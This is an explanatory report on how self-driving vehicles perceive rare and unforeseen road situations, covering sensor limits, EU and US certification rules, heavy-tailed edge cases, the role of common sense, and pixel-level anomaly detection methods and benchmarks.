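# Certifying how self-driving vehicles perceive rare and unforeseen situations

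## What does a self-driving system perceive, and what would certifying it mean?

A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle in which hardware and software do the driving, with no person steering, braking or watching the road. Cameras and other sensors measure the surroundings, a computer turns the measurements into a description of what is where, and other software chooses a path and controls the steering and brakes. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) lists Atlanta, Austin, Las Vegas, Los Angeles and Phoenix among the cities that already have highly automated taxis or ride-hailing.

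Somebody has to decide whether such a vehicle is safe enough for public roads. Engineers can test everyday driving, such as keeping a lane or stopping at a red light, by describing the situation, staging it on a test track and measuring the result. These tests don't cover objects and events that nobody has described. Universities, research institutes and developers have worked for years on ways to assess automated vehicles, but according to the Congressional Research Service they still do not agree on one.

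### A ladder in the lane

An aluminium ladder has slid off a builder's van and lies across the middle lane of a motorway at midday. A self-driving car approaches at 120 km/h, about 33 metres per second. If the system needs half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the car covers about 17 metres before it begins to slow and another 33.3² / (2 × 6), or about 93 metres, before it stops. To stop in its lane without hitting the ladder, the car has to detect it from about 110 metres away.

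Many systems carry three kinds of sensor: cameras, lidar and radar. A camera records a grid of coloured pixels many times a second. Its images are rich in texture but don't measure distance directly, and at 110 metres a ladder lying flat appears as a few thin pale lines, much like road paint. Lidar fires laser pulses and times their echoes to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. If neighbouring beams are 0.1 degrees apart vertically, they are 19 centimetres apart at 110 metres, and a ladder with rails 8 centimetres high can lie between them. Radar sends radio waves and measures distance and relative speed, even in rain. But designers often tune radar software to play down echoes from stationary objects, including crash barriers and sign gantries, so that the car does not brake for bridges. The ladder is also stationary, so its echo may be played down too. Koopman and Widen (2024),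 in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, treat such limits as permanent, since any system with external sensors has to build its model of the world from limited, incomplete and noisy information.

Perception software then has to find the ladder in these data. Its first step, detection, outputs a list of boxes, each with a position, a size and usually a confidence score. Detection can miss an object, report one that isn't there, or get the size or position wrong. Lowering the confidence threshold reduces the number of missed objects but also makes the software report more shadows as objects, and a car that brakes hard for a shadow on a motorway endangers whoever is behind it.

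Classification gives each box a label, such as car, lorry, pedestrian, cyclist or traffic cone, from a list that the developers fixed before training. "Ladder" may well not be on the list. In that case the classifier spreads its confidence over the labels it has. It then labels the ladder as a barrier or generic debris, or gives it a label with so little confidence that later software ignores it.

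Tracking links the boxes across frames and gives each object an identity and a velocity. A ladder that appears in one frame, vanishes for two and then returns looks much like sensor noise, which trackers are designed to discard. Prediction adds the likely paths of everything nearby over the next few seconds. The ladder's path is easy to predict, but the driver in the next lane has noticed it too and may swerve. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) describes a test car that failed at the prediction stage. While turning right at a T-junction, the car detected and tracked a pedestrian correctly, but it did not predict that the pedestrian would cross and did not slow down, and the human driver took over.

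Planning outputs a trajectory, which specifies the car's position and speed at each instant of the next few seconds. Here the options are to brake, change lane or drive over the object. The right choice depends on what the object is, since a car can roll over a flattened cardboard box but a ladder can burst a tyre or jam under the floor. So a classification error leads to a planning error even if the planner has no flaw. Last, the control software converts the trajectory into steering angle and brake pressure. This can also fail (on wet asphalt the car may not reach a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared), but it is the part engineers understand best.

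Open-source platforms such as Apollo and Autoware keep these stages in separate modules, as *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) notes; some developers now merge several of them into one large neural network. Separate modules at least let outsiders inspect the intermediate outputs. Fu and colleagues did so with three driving systems, Apollo, Autoware.Auto and openpilot, in identical simulated traffic at one crossroads, at midday and in clear weather. They found 42 wrong outputs, including 23 missed objects: 2 by Apollo, 4 by Autoware.Auto and 17 by openpilot. These counts are a poor basis for ranking the systems, because the software is several years old and openpilot, a camera system for motorways, was tested at a crossroads. A more informative result is that Apollo, the strongest of the three, registered a fast cyclist only after the bicycle had crossed the car's path, while Autoware.Auto,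 in a version for parking, detected the cyclist earlier.

### What the law calls these things

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the combination of hardware and software "collectively capable of performing the entire DDT on a sustained basis" within a stated operational design domain (ODD). DDT stands for dynamic driving task, the real-time work of operating the vehicle, which excludes choosing where to go. The ODD is the "operating conditions under which a given ADS is specifically designed to function", including restrictions of weather, place and time of day. Object and event detection and response means "monitoring the driving environment and executing an appropriate response", so it covers everything from the first echo off the ladder to the braking. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing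 Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the text in March 2026 but did not change the three definitions quoted here.

The ladder is inside the ODD. A developer can restrict a car to motorways, daylight and dry roads, but restricting it to motorways without ladders wouldn't help, because the car would have to detect the ladder to know that it had left its domain. Koopman and Widen add that without a human driver, the ADS has to enforce its own limits and needs a safe response for when an unforeseen event suddenly puts it outside its domain.

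The engineering association SAE defines six levels of driving automation in *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Level 0 means no driving automation, and Levels 1 and 2 assist a driver who must keep watching the road. At Level 3, the system drives but can require a person to take over. A Level 4 system, such as a driverless taxi, needs no person within its operational design domain (ODD), and a Level 5 system would drive anywhere. Only systems at Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving systems (ADS).

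### Broken, or not good enough

Suppose the car hits the ladder because a stone cracked the lidar or a memory error froze a processor. Either would be a fault, which the European Commission defines as "an abnormal condition that can cause a failure". ISO 26262, an international standard from 2011, covers faults. Engineers have good remedies for them, such as duplicate hardware, error-correcting memory and watchdog circuits that detect when a program hangs.

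Perhaps nothing was broken, and the lidar fired and the network ran on time, but the output was still an empty lane. This is a functional insufficiency, which is covered by a newer standard, ISO 21448, "Safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). The insufficiency may be in the specification or in the performance. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives a motorway example of each: a specification that left out uncommon road signs, and a front radar with too short a range. With the ladder, either nobody wrote a requirement for detecting objects that low, or somebody did and the lidar's resolution was too coarse to meet it. Either weakness can stay harmless for years until a triggering condition, such as low sun or an odd-shaped object, makes it cause dangerous behaviour.

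The difference matters a great deal to anyone who has to inspect such a car. A fault tends to leave a trace inside the machine, such as a failed self-test or an out-of-range voltage, but a missed ladder may leave none and may show up only when the car's output is compared with the actual road. Fu and colleagues made that comparison by eye, checking the street against the in-car display in 32 public videos of test drives, a little over ten hours in all. They found 71 scenarios with a wrong output, and judged that 62 of them could have ended in a collision or other hazard if the driver had not stepped in or other road users had behaved differently.

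Fu and colleagues also sorted more than 2,500 disengagements (moments when a test car left automated mode) from the reports that companies filed in California for 2021. Insufficiencies caused five times as many as faults did. *The Safety Shell* (2023) puts the shares at 69% and 14%, which is the same ratio, but these figures may well come from the same count and so should not be treated as independent confirmation. The company reports are often vague, as Fu and colleagues admit, and people tend to post videos in which something happens. The factor of five is not a reliable estimate for a 2026 car. It is easier to believe that insufficiencies outnumber faults, because the industry has worked on preventing faults for a long time.

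### Why nobody can check a classifier against its specification

Engineers usually verify a component by writing down what it must do and then showing that it does it. This works for the braking logic. Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the car closes on it, so it is 3.3 seconds for the ladder at 110 metres. A rule such as "brake when the time to collision falls below 3.5 seconds" covers every distance and speed, and they can check the code against it line by line.

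A comparable rule for the classifier would have to determine whether any possible arrangement of pixels shows a ladder, and no one can write that rule. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) asks, "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" People recognise pedestrians without being able to say how, so developers train a network on examples. ISO 26262, however, assumes that a component's safety requirements are complete and that engineers can verify each refinement of the design against them.

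A training set cannot stand in for a specification, because it is a finite list of cases, whereas a specification covers all cases, including those nobody has encountered. Training is not verification either, because it fits the network to those same examples. A perfect score on a million labelled images logically implies nothing about the next image. Confidence about the next image is statistical and depends on that image resembling the earlier ones, an assumption that fails when an odd object appears on a motorway.

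Partial specifications do exist. "Report any solid object more than 8 centimetres high, in the car's own lane, from 110 metres" is a sensible requirement that does not depend on a list of categories. The European Commission now has something similar for automated parking, where the manufacturer specifies the smallest road user that the system can detect and testers place an object of that kind in the car's way. Testers can fail a car that does not meet such a requirement, but passing their trials does not prove that a car will always meet it. Trials with a ladder, a plank and a lost tyre, in sun and in rain, are only samples, and nobody can yet establish from the millions of numbers inside a large network that the requirement holds for all objects in all light.

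### Three things that "certify" can mean

In Europe, certification means approval before sale. An approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, assesses the ADS against the technical specifications in the regulation, and the manufacturer receives a type-approval certificate. Tests alone cannot cover such a complex system, so the European Commission also requires documentation showing that the ADS is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios. The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted its own regulation on approving such systems in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks these rules.

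The United States has no such step. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal standards, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply. NHTSA explains that there is no "type approval" and no permit before sale. The standards cover equipment such as brake hoses, mirrors and seat belts. Most Level 4 vehicles so far have kept their steering wheels and pedals and meet these standards. A driverless car can therefore be validly certified even if no one outside the company has examined whether it detects a ladder. The Office of Management and Budget's federal agenda lists an NHTSA rulemaking on ADS performance tests, but the entry describes a request for public comment, and the tests are still to come.

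NHTSA can act after a problem appears. It can investigate, which generally takes between 4 and 18 months, and it can require a recall. According to Koopman and Widen, it looks for a specific behaviour or defect that it can connect with a pattern of losses. This approach suits a defect such as a brake that fails in the same way on a thousand cars. Rare hazards are less likely to form a pattern. A ladder one year and a mattress the next might lead to only one crash each, with a different cause in the software each time.

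"Certified" can also mean that a company, or an assessor it pays, declares conformity with a voluntary standard. These standards include ISO 26262; ISO 21448, which sets out a procedure for reducing the number of unknown dangerous situations; and UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles. UL 4600 centers on the safety case, a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Koopman and Widen point out that the developer who writes the safety case also has latitude to define "safe".

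The three meanings can mix. A bill that US House committee leaders released in May 2026 would have makers of driverless trucks certify their own systems with a safety case. FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* describes a safety case as putting "claims, arguments and evidence on the table". For the ladder, the claim might be that the car avoids low objects in its lane. The argument might be that camera and lidar rarely miss the same object at the same time, and the evidence would be test results that support it.

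Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the safety measures. Every safety case has some, and any approval means accepting it. The European Commission considers a risk unreasonable if it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A developer can estimate the residual risk from ladders by running trials. But residual risk also includes objects that nobody thought to put on the test track, and *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) holds that no one can fully specify or anticipate the domain in which these vehicles operate.

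## Why are road situations open-ended, and why does that call for world knowledge?

Developers can never be sure they have listed every situation a car could meet. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, attribute much of this difficulty to the open world and not to machine learning alone. Developers can reduce the uncertainty by studying the roads where the car will drive, but they can't eliminate it. A car that ran entirely on hand-written rules would have the same problem, because the people who write the rules can't foresee everything.

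### How a situation can be new

The ladder is the simplest kind of surprise, an object that the developers left off their list. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, mentions a stranger one in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. He has seen stop signs at naval air stations where drivers give way to jet fighters.

Familiar objects can also appear in unfamiliar states. A pickup on the back of a tow truck may face backwards, and software that predicts motion from the direction a vehicle faces will get the pickup's path wrong. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data came from places without rain or roadworks.

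Sometimes every element is ordinary and only the combination is rare. *Introducing edge cases* (Kalisvaart, 2021) gives the example of a tight roundabout, low sun, a slippery road and a cyclist on a motorway. Fifty ordinary conditions can be combined into 1,225 pairs, 19,600 triples and 230,300 groups of four. Many of these combinations are harmless or physically impossible, but somebody has to work out which, and no test team could stage even a tenth of them.

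In other scenes, the meaning matters more than the shapes. A police officer who waves a car through a red light overrides the signal for that car, but an arm raised to greet a friend has almost the same outline. Koopman compares two people next to a stop sign. If the sign is on a fixed post and a pedestrian is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The training data will contain plenty of people, poles and stop signs, so a car can detect all three correctly and still do the wrong thing. People pictured on a billboard, an example from *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022), have the same shape as pedestrians but will never cross the road.

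The road also changes after developers have finished a vehicle's software. New kinds of vehicle appear, such as the rental scooters that spread through many cities within a few years. Customs vary by place and date. Koopman's examples include Halloween, the first day of school and the chairs that residents put in the street to reserve a parking space.

Some rare events can be foreseen. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) gives the example of the 1987 stock market crash, which a few people had thought possible but almost everyone else had not. A mattress on a motorway is rare, but anyone can list it as a hazard. Hazards that nobody has listed are harder for an approval authority to address because it can't request tests for them.

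### Sorting the cases by level

*Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) sorts corner cases into five levels, from those expected to be easiest to detect in camera images to those expected to be hardest.

| Level | What is unusual | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Some or all of the pixel values | A leaf on the windscreen, or glare at the end of a tunnel |
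| Domain | The surroundings as a whole | Heavy snow, or traffic on the left after the Channel Tunnel |
| Object | A thing absent from the training data | A bear in a residential street |
| Scene | Familiar things in an odd place or number | A fallen tree, or a demonstration |
| Scenario | A course of events over several images | A person steps out from behind a parked construction trailer |

"Corner case" here means the same as "edge case". Kalisvaart reserves "corner case" for problems that arise only when several conditions coincide, but few authors distinguish the terms so strictly.

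The levels describe the images, so none of them covers what a scene means. A ball in a residential street is a familiar object in an ordinary place, even though a child may run after it. Breitenstein and colleagues list the shadow of a hidden pedestrian under "object", although the shadow matters only because of the person who casts it.

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, have a different complaint. They think that such lists reflect what people find difficult and ignore what the software has learned. One taxonomy they discuss counts a traffic jam as an anomaly (as Breitenstein and colleagues do), but the Level 3 systems from BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams. They propose to define corner cases by the training data instead. Let P be the distribution of the images x and labels y on which the developers trained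 the model. A new image with its correct label is then a corner case if

P(x, y) ≈ 0.

A ladder on a sunny motorway is a "semantic" corner case because the image as a whole resembles the training images, but the ladder and its label are new. Fog over ordinary traffic is a "co-variate" corner case because it makes the image look unfamiliar without introducing new labels. Fog is no longer a corner case once developers add enough foggy images to the training set.

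This definition is tidier but harder to apply than it looks. A finite training set contains no exact copy of a new photograph, so strictly speaking P is zero for every new image, and the result depends on how the developer measures similarity. The same ladder can also be a corner case for one manufacturer and not for another, and an authority can't tell which without access to the training data.

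Rare situations are not necessarily difficult. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that a model may handle some cases well even if nobody saw them during development, while a pedestrian who is almost completely hidden is hard for any single sensor to detect. Koopman's own definition of an edge case is broader still, covering any situation in which a car makes a mistake without defective equipment. Defined this way, the term can't be used to explain why a mistake happened, but the definition works well for his aim of stopping companies from using "edge case" as an excuse.

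### The heavy tail in numbers

Suppose a car can meet a thousand kinds of dangerous surprise, each once per million miles. On average it will meet one surprise per thousand miles, since 1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/1,000. If it can instead meet a million kinds, each once per billion miles, the overall rate is the same, so no one could tell the two cases apart from the incident rate alone.

If there are only a thousand kinds of surprise, engineers can eliminate the problem by fixing a thousand. If there are a million kinds, fixing a thousand removes only 0.1% of the problem, and the car drives 1,001 miles between surprises instead of 1,000.

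A developer could get some idea of how many kinds of surprise there are by checking how often they repeat. In ten million miles, the car meets about 10,000 surprises. If there were a thousand kinds, each would turn up about ten times, but if there were a million, only about 50 of the 10,000 surprises would be repeats.

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, does the same calculation for a test programme of a billion miles, which he puts at about 25 round trips on every road in the world. He assumes one unsafe surprise per million miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each kind appears once per 100 million miles, so the testers encounter each about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each appears once per 100 billion miles, and the testers find about 1% of them. Fixing all of those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles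 to 1.01 million.

This is a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very many kinds of event are each extremely rare but together common enough to matter. Very rare events matter for road safety because serious crashes are themselves rare. Germany had one fatality for every 226 million kilometres driven in 2016, according to figures Kalisvaart quotes. Koopman concludes in the blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, waiting for failures and fixing them.

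This conclusion is tentative because Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide, and the calculations depend on simplifying assumptions. Each example treats all kinds of situation as equally frequent. On real roads some are more common than others, so early fixes help a great deal and later ones help less and less. That changes the speed of progress more than the conclusion.

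A more serious assumption is that each fix removes exactly one kind of surprise. A better lidar might deal with ladders, planks, lost tyres and hundreds of other low objects at once. If every fix covered a thousand kinds of surprise, a thousand fixes would be enough for a million. The number of fixes needed therefore depends on how widely each one generalises, which is also the question behind much of the argument about common sense.

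### Looking for rare things in 423,798 images

Nobody has counted the kinds of surprise that occur on real roads, but *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) made a more limited count of rare things in photographs. The team, from Mercedes-Benz and Esslingen University of Applied Sciences, combined 11 existing driving datasets, totalling 423,798 images. Annotators checked every image for 90 classes, including deer, wheelchairs, boat trailers, office chairs and open car boots. The work took eight months, at more than a minute per image.

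SearchAD's training and validation sets contain 344,966 images. Each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 of these, which is less than one image in 1,300, and some appear in fewer than 50. Earlier collections made rare objects seem more common than they are because their makers selected unusual scenes. Classes in CODA, a well-known dataset of corner cases, are about a tenth as frequent as the common classes in BDD100K, an ordinary driving dataset. Classes in SearchAD are often ten times rarer than those in CODA, so a developer who relied on CODA could greatly overestimate how often cars meet such objects.

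Annotators found 56 of the 90 object classes in the 80,314 images from nuScenes, but 86 in the 25,000 images from Mapillary Vistas. This suggests that a developer who wants to cover rare objects should care about the variety of images at least as much as the number.

None of this proves that the tail is heavy in Koopman's sense. The researchers fixed the list of 90 classes in advance, so their count can't show how many kinds of objects are missing from the list. The annotators also had catch-all labels such as "other" animals, but these don't separate one new kind from another. Some of the source datasets include consecutive video frames, so several images may show the same deer, and the count doesn't measure how often objects appear per mile driven. It does show that many objects that are easy to name are so rare that a large dataset holds only a few dozen examples of each.

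Even those few dozen are hard to find. Embacher and colleagues asked several models to search the test images from a written description, such as "pedestrian with sticks or crutches", and to rank the images by how well they matched. The best model scored 14.27% in mean average precision, where 100% would mean ranking all the correct images first. Searches for cows returned traffic signs with a picture of a cow, and dirty windscreens were mistaken for fog. Small objects were especially difficult. One model, BLIP2, scored 13.51% on the largest third of the objects and 1.45% on the smallest third. These search scores don't measure how well a car would detect a cow in front of it, but they do mean that a company may already have recorded the object it needs for training and be unable to find it.

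### A red light that never changes

A person would probably manage most of these things the first time they met them. In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021), Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque, computer scientists who have worked on knowledge representation since the early 1980s, think current systems lack this ability. They call it common sense, which they define as the ability to use "ordinary, everyday, experiential knowledge" to achieve practical goals. They argue that people do much of their driving by routine and use common sense when something unusual interrupts it. AI systems can handle the routine, often very well, but lack the common sense to handle interruptions. Brachman and Levesque conclude that nobody should deploy an autonomous system that lacks common sense.

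In their best-known example, from the 2022 book *Machines like Us*, Brachman and Levesque imagine a driverless car on its way to collect groceries. It stops at a red light, and the light stays red. The car perceives the light correctly, so it waits indefinitely. Kautz (2023), in a review of the book also titled *Machines Like Us*, explains how an agent with common sense would reason.

After five minutes at a red light, the agent notices that the light has stayed red for longer than normal. The signal may be broken, in which case the agent can turn round, go down a block and cross at the next junction. But if it hears a marching band and the date is 4 July, there is probably a parade, because bands march in parades and Americans hold parades on that date. A parade closes the whole street, so the next junction is probably closed too, and the agent should find a route that avoids the parade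 or go to a similar shop. This reasoning requires knowledge about signals, holidays, music and groceries, which a better camera would not supply.

Henry Kautz, an AI researcher, likes the book's example but not its method. Any observation has an unlimited number of possible explanations, and he doubts that a system can choose between them with rules about what is typical, because it would need a separate rule to break every tie. He would use probabilities instead. If a broken signal is ordinarily 50 times as likely as a parade, and a driver is 1,000 times as likely to hear a band when there is a parade, then hearing a band makes the parade 1,000/50 = 20 times as likely as the broken signal. The arithmetic is easy, and Kautz agrees with the book that the hard part is knowing that bands have anything to do with traffic lights.

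World knowledge can help a driver avoid a danger that sensors can't detect. Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h past a row of parked cars in a residential street when a ball rolls across the road. Perception detects a small round object, and prediction correctly finds that it will be gone before the car arrives. If the car considers only the ball, it has no reason to brake. A human driver would realize that somebody has just lost the ball, probably a child, and that children run after balls without looking. The parked cars would hide the child from every sensor on the vehicle, but the driver would still slow down at once because of what the ball implies.

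Suppose the child then runs out 15 metres ahead. With the reaction time and braking assumed for the ladder, a car at 30 km/h stops after 10 metres. A car still going at 50 km/h needs 23 metres to stop, so it hits the child at about 35 km/h.

Schmidt and colleagues admit that their definition does not cover cases like this one. The image does not contain the information the system needs, so the system has to get it from earlier images or prior knowledge.

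### Can a car do without common sense?

Perhaps the car doesn't need to understand the ball, because a fixed rule to drive slowly past parked cars would protect the child just as well. The car could also avoid anything solid without identifying it, and slow down whenever it is unsure. Koopman's 2018 slides describe a design of this type. A complicated "doer", which may use machine learning, decides how to drive, and a much simpler "checker" intervenes if the vehicle is about to leave a set of states that engineers have defined as safe. This helps with certification because engineers can verify the checker by traditional methods.

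Avoiding all solid objects deals with a large part of the problem, because the car then doesn't need a category for ladders or bears. But a car without common sense is slower, because it has to drive at 30 km/h past every row of parked cars, whereas a person can wait to slow down until something suggests children are nearby.

But the checker still has to know where the solid objects are. Koopman's slide on validating each part of an autonomous vehicle gives a method for the control software and the planner, but has three question marks next to machine learning. Some hazards aren't obstacles. Fresh concrete and flood water are as flat as a road, and a post in Communications of the ACM mockingly calls a driverless car getting stuck in concrete "a novel edge case." The rule also doesn't help a car decide when to go at the construction worker's stop sign. And a car that stops whenever it is unsure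 may stop on a railway crossing.

Another option is to restrict the ODD. Schmidt and colleagues observe that existing systems already need particular weather, road types and mapped areas to work reliably. If a restriction removes 90% of a million equally rare kinds of surprise, the car meets one surprise every 10,000 miles instead of one every 1,000. That is a far larger improvement than a thousand separate fixes achieved. But 100,000 kinds remain, and the next thousand fixes will remove only 1% of them. Koopman partly accepts the case for restriction. He thinks that robotaxis currently need remote assistance (staff who advise the vehicle from a distance) unless they operate within very tight limits. But companies want to grow, and every new city brings back some of the surprises that the restriction had excluded.

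The most ambitious reply is that more data and larger models will generalise, so that one fix covers many kinds. Schmidt, who works at BMW, and his colleagues expect developers to resolve corner cases by adding well-chosen samples or altering existing images. *SearchAD* offers a little support for this view. Further training on the dataset raised BLIP2's score from 9.14% to 12.06%. The retrained model also found caravans in images from six of the 11 source datasets, although 76% of the training images with caravans came from one of them, so some of what it learned about caravans carried over to other cameras and places. But caravans were one of the listed kinds, and the score is still low.

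Koopman doesn't believe that data will be enough. He expects the heavy tail to remain unsolved for the foreseeable future, and he thinks that catching enough edge cases for an acceptable residual risk is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. He argues that companies conceded the point when they hired remote staff to supply the common sense their cars lack. This is a little uncharitable, since a company might employ such staff and still expect to need fewer of them each year. His stronger evidence is a *Wired* report from March 2026 about a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo train its robotaxis to stop for school buses. School buses are neither unknown nor especially rare, so if extra training can fail there, developers can't assume that one fix will cover many kinds of surprise.

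Brachman and Levesque have shifted somewhat since their book, in which they wrote that AI could not have common sense without explicit symbols and rules for reasoning with them. That position is hard to maintain now that large language models acquire a great deal of everyday knowledge from text without anyone writing it down as rules. In *The need for common sense in AI systems*, a later interview with TechTarget, both are cautiously excited about these models. They still hold that nobody should release an autonomous system without common sense, and Levesque objects that even the developers hardly understand how a language model arrives at a particular answer. He also says that the right principles have to guide what a system does, not just what it says when asked. For example, a car could explain why a ball in the road suggests a child is nearby and still pass the parked cars at 50 km/h.

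## How can perception notice an object it was never trained on?

A car can't reason about an unfamiliar object until its perception software detects that something is there. The software can do this by estimating how much the sensor data differ from the training data, or by measuring where there is solid matter without identifying it.

### Why a fixed list has no place for a ladder

Much camera software performs semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel of an image. Researchers often train it on Cityscapes, a set of street images with 19 classes such as road, car and person. For each pixel, the network computes one number per class, known as a logit. The softmax function then turns the K logits z₁ to z_K into probabilities:

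p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)].

A pixel's class probabilities add up to 1 whatever the camera is pointing at. Suppose the only classes are road, car and person, and a pixel on a ladder gets logits of 3, 0 and 0. The probability of "road" is then e³/(e³ + 1 + 1), or 91%. If all three logits were equal, each class would get 33% and the software would still have to assign the pixel to one of them.

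Object detectors include a "background" class for everything that isn't an object of interest, so they don't have to assign every region of an image to a known object class. In training, background means whatever the annotators left unmarked. If a few training images contain a plank or a ladder that nobody marked, the detector learns to treat planks and ladders as background. An unknown object may therefore get no box at all, which is usually worse for the planner than a wrong label.

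A deep neural network can assign very high confidence to an output that breaks physical laws, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air, so high confidence doesn't rule out an error. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) lists this "lack of plausibility" among five basic limitations of these networks.

### From confidence to novelty

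The oldest novelty score uses confidence anyway. It subtracts the maximum softmax probability from 1:

S = 1 − max p_k.

The ladder pixel scores 0.09. The software flags any pixel that scores above a threshold chosen by the developers. A threshold of 0.05 would catch the ladder, but it would also flag every ordinary pixel the network is less than 95% sure about, including many along the outlines of cars and people.

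Softmax also throws away information, because it depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 10, 5 and 5 give the same top probability as 5, 0 and 0, namely 98.7%. The energy score keeps the overall level:

E = −T · log[exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)],

where T is a constant, often 1. The first set of logits has an energy of −10.01 and the second −5.01. Familiar objects tend to produce large logits and therefore low energy, so the second pixel looks more suspicious. This is only a tendency, and a strange object can produce large logits too.

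Another approach ignores the class scores and looks at an earlier stage of the network, where an encoder has turned the image into a grid of features (long lists of numbers that describe each part of the picture). Schmidt and colleagues average these features over the whole image to get a single vector Z′. They store the vectors of all the training images, and score a new image by its distance from the 50th nearest of them:

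s = −‖Z′ − Z₍₅₀₎‖².

A strongly negative score means that few training images resemble the new one. Another version of the method fits a mixture of Gaussians (bell-shaped distributions) to the stored vectors and measures the density at Z′. After training on Cityscapes, which has no bad weather, this version had a false-positive rate of only 0.33% on a dataset of fog, rain, snow and night scenes when the threshold was low enough to catch 95% of cases. Averaging the network's uncertainty over all pixels gave rates of about 90% to 100%, too high to be useful.

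Measuring the distance between whole images works well for detecting snow, but poorly for detecting an object as small as a ladder. A ladder that covers 2,000 pixels of a two-million-pixel image contributes only 0.1% of the average. Schmidt and colleagues encountered this limit when they covered parts of images with white boxes to imitate a sensor fault. Their method did not reliably detect boxes smaller than 0.7% of the image, and they excluded those from the analysis.

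Most recent methods for road anomalies therefore score each pixel, but they use networks that divide the image into regions first. Each of the network's Q "queries" proposes one region. It outputs a mask m_q with a value between 0 and 1 at every pixel, and a probability c_q(k) that the region belongs to class k. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, combine them like this for the pixel at (i, j):

P(k, i, j) = Σ_q c_q(k) · m_q(i, j)

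S(i, j) = 1 − max_k P(k, i, j).

Suppose a region that is 95% likely to be road covers an asphalt pixel with a mask value of 0.98. Then P for road is 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93, and the novelty score is 1 − 0.93 = 0.07. For a pixel on the ladder, a road region might have a mask value of only 0.3 and a class probability of 0.9, and a car region 0.1 and 0.8. P is then 0.27 for road and 0.08 for car, so the novelty score is 1 − 0.27 = 0.73. The P values don't have to add up to 1, so a pixel can belong to no region at all, which softmax alone does not allow.

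Mu and colleagues refine this score with a small extra module that processes only patches scoring above 0.1, compares them with their neighbours and draws a cleaner outline of the anomaly. To train it, they cut objects out of Cityscapes images and moved them onto the road, which gave them more than 6,000 training images after people had removed the implausible ones. Earlier researchers pasted in objects from general photo collections, but Mu and colleagues think this teaches a network to detect little more than unfamiliar textures. A traffic cone, for example, has a familiar texture and is harmless at the roadside, but it's an obstacle in the lane.

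### Crates, toys and simulated fog

For *Lost and Found*, an early benchmark, researchers put small items such as crates and toys on real streets and filmed them from a car. Fishyscapes reuses part of this footage and adds a "Static" set, in which the unusual objects are inserted digitally. SegmentMeIfYouCan has an Obstacle track with small objects on the road and an Anomaly track with stranger scenes. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of such datasets, the unusual objects in the Anomaly track are a real part of each photograph and fall outside the 19 Cityscapes classes.

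The two standard measures are average precision (AP) and FPR95. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that really are anomalous, and AP summarises it over all possible thresholds, with 100% being perfect. FPR95 is the share of normal pixels that the software flags by mistake when the threshold is set to catch 95% of anomalous pixels (95% recall). In a two-million-pixel image, an FPR95 of 10% means about 200,000 falsely flagged pixels, and 0.06% means about 1,200.

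The table combines figures from Mu and colleagues and from *OoDDINO* (2025). Each cell gives AP first and FPR95 second, both in per cent.

| Method | Fishyscapes Lost and Found | SegmentMeIfYouCan Anomaly | SegmentMeIfYouCan Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax (2017) | 40.3 / 10.4 | – | – |
| PEBAL (2022) | 58.8 / 4.8 | 49.1 / 40.8 | 5.0 / 12.7 |
| RbA (2023) | 70.8 / 6.3 | 90.9 / 11.6 | 91.8 / 0.5 |
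| OoDDINO (2025) | 93.1 / 0.06 | 85.6 / 7.7 | 94.5 / 0.05 |
| PixOOD (2026) | 93.6 / 0.5 | 68.9 / 54.3 | 88.9 / 0.3 |
| LARAD (2026) | 77.8 / 11.6 | 96.6 / 2.5 | 90.6 / 0.07 |

PEBAL, a 2022 method that builds on the energy score, reached 5% on SegmentMeIfYouCan's Obstacle track, and several methods now exceed 90%. The benchmark's correct answers are secret, so developers can't simply tune their methods to them.

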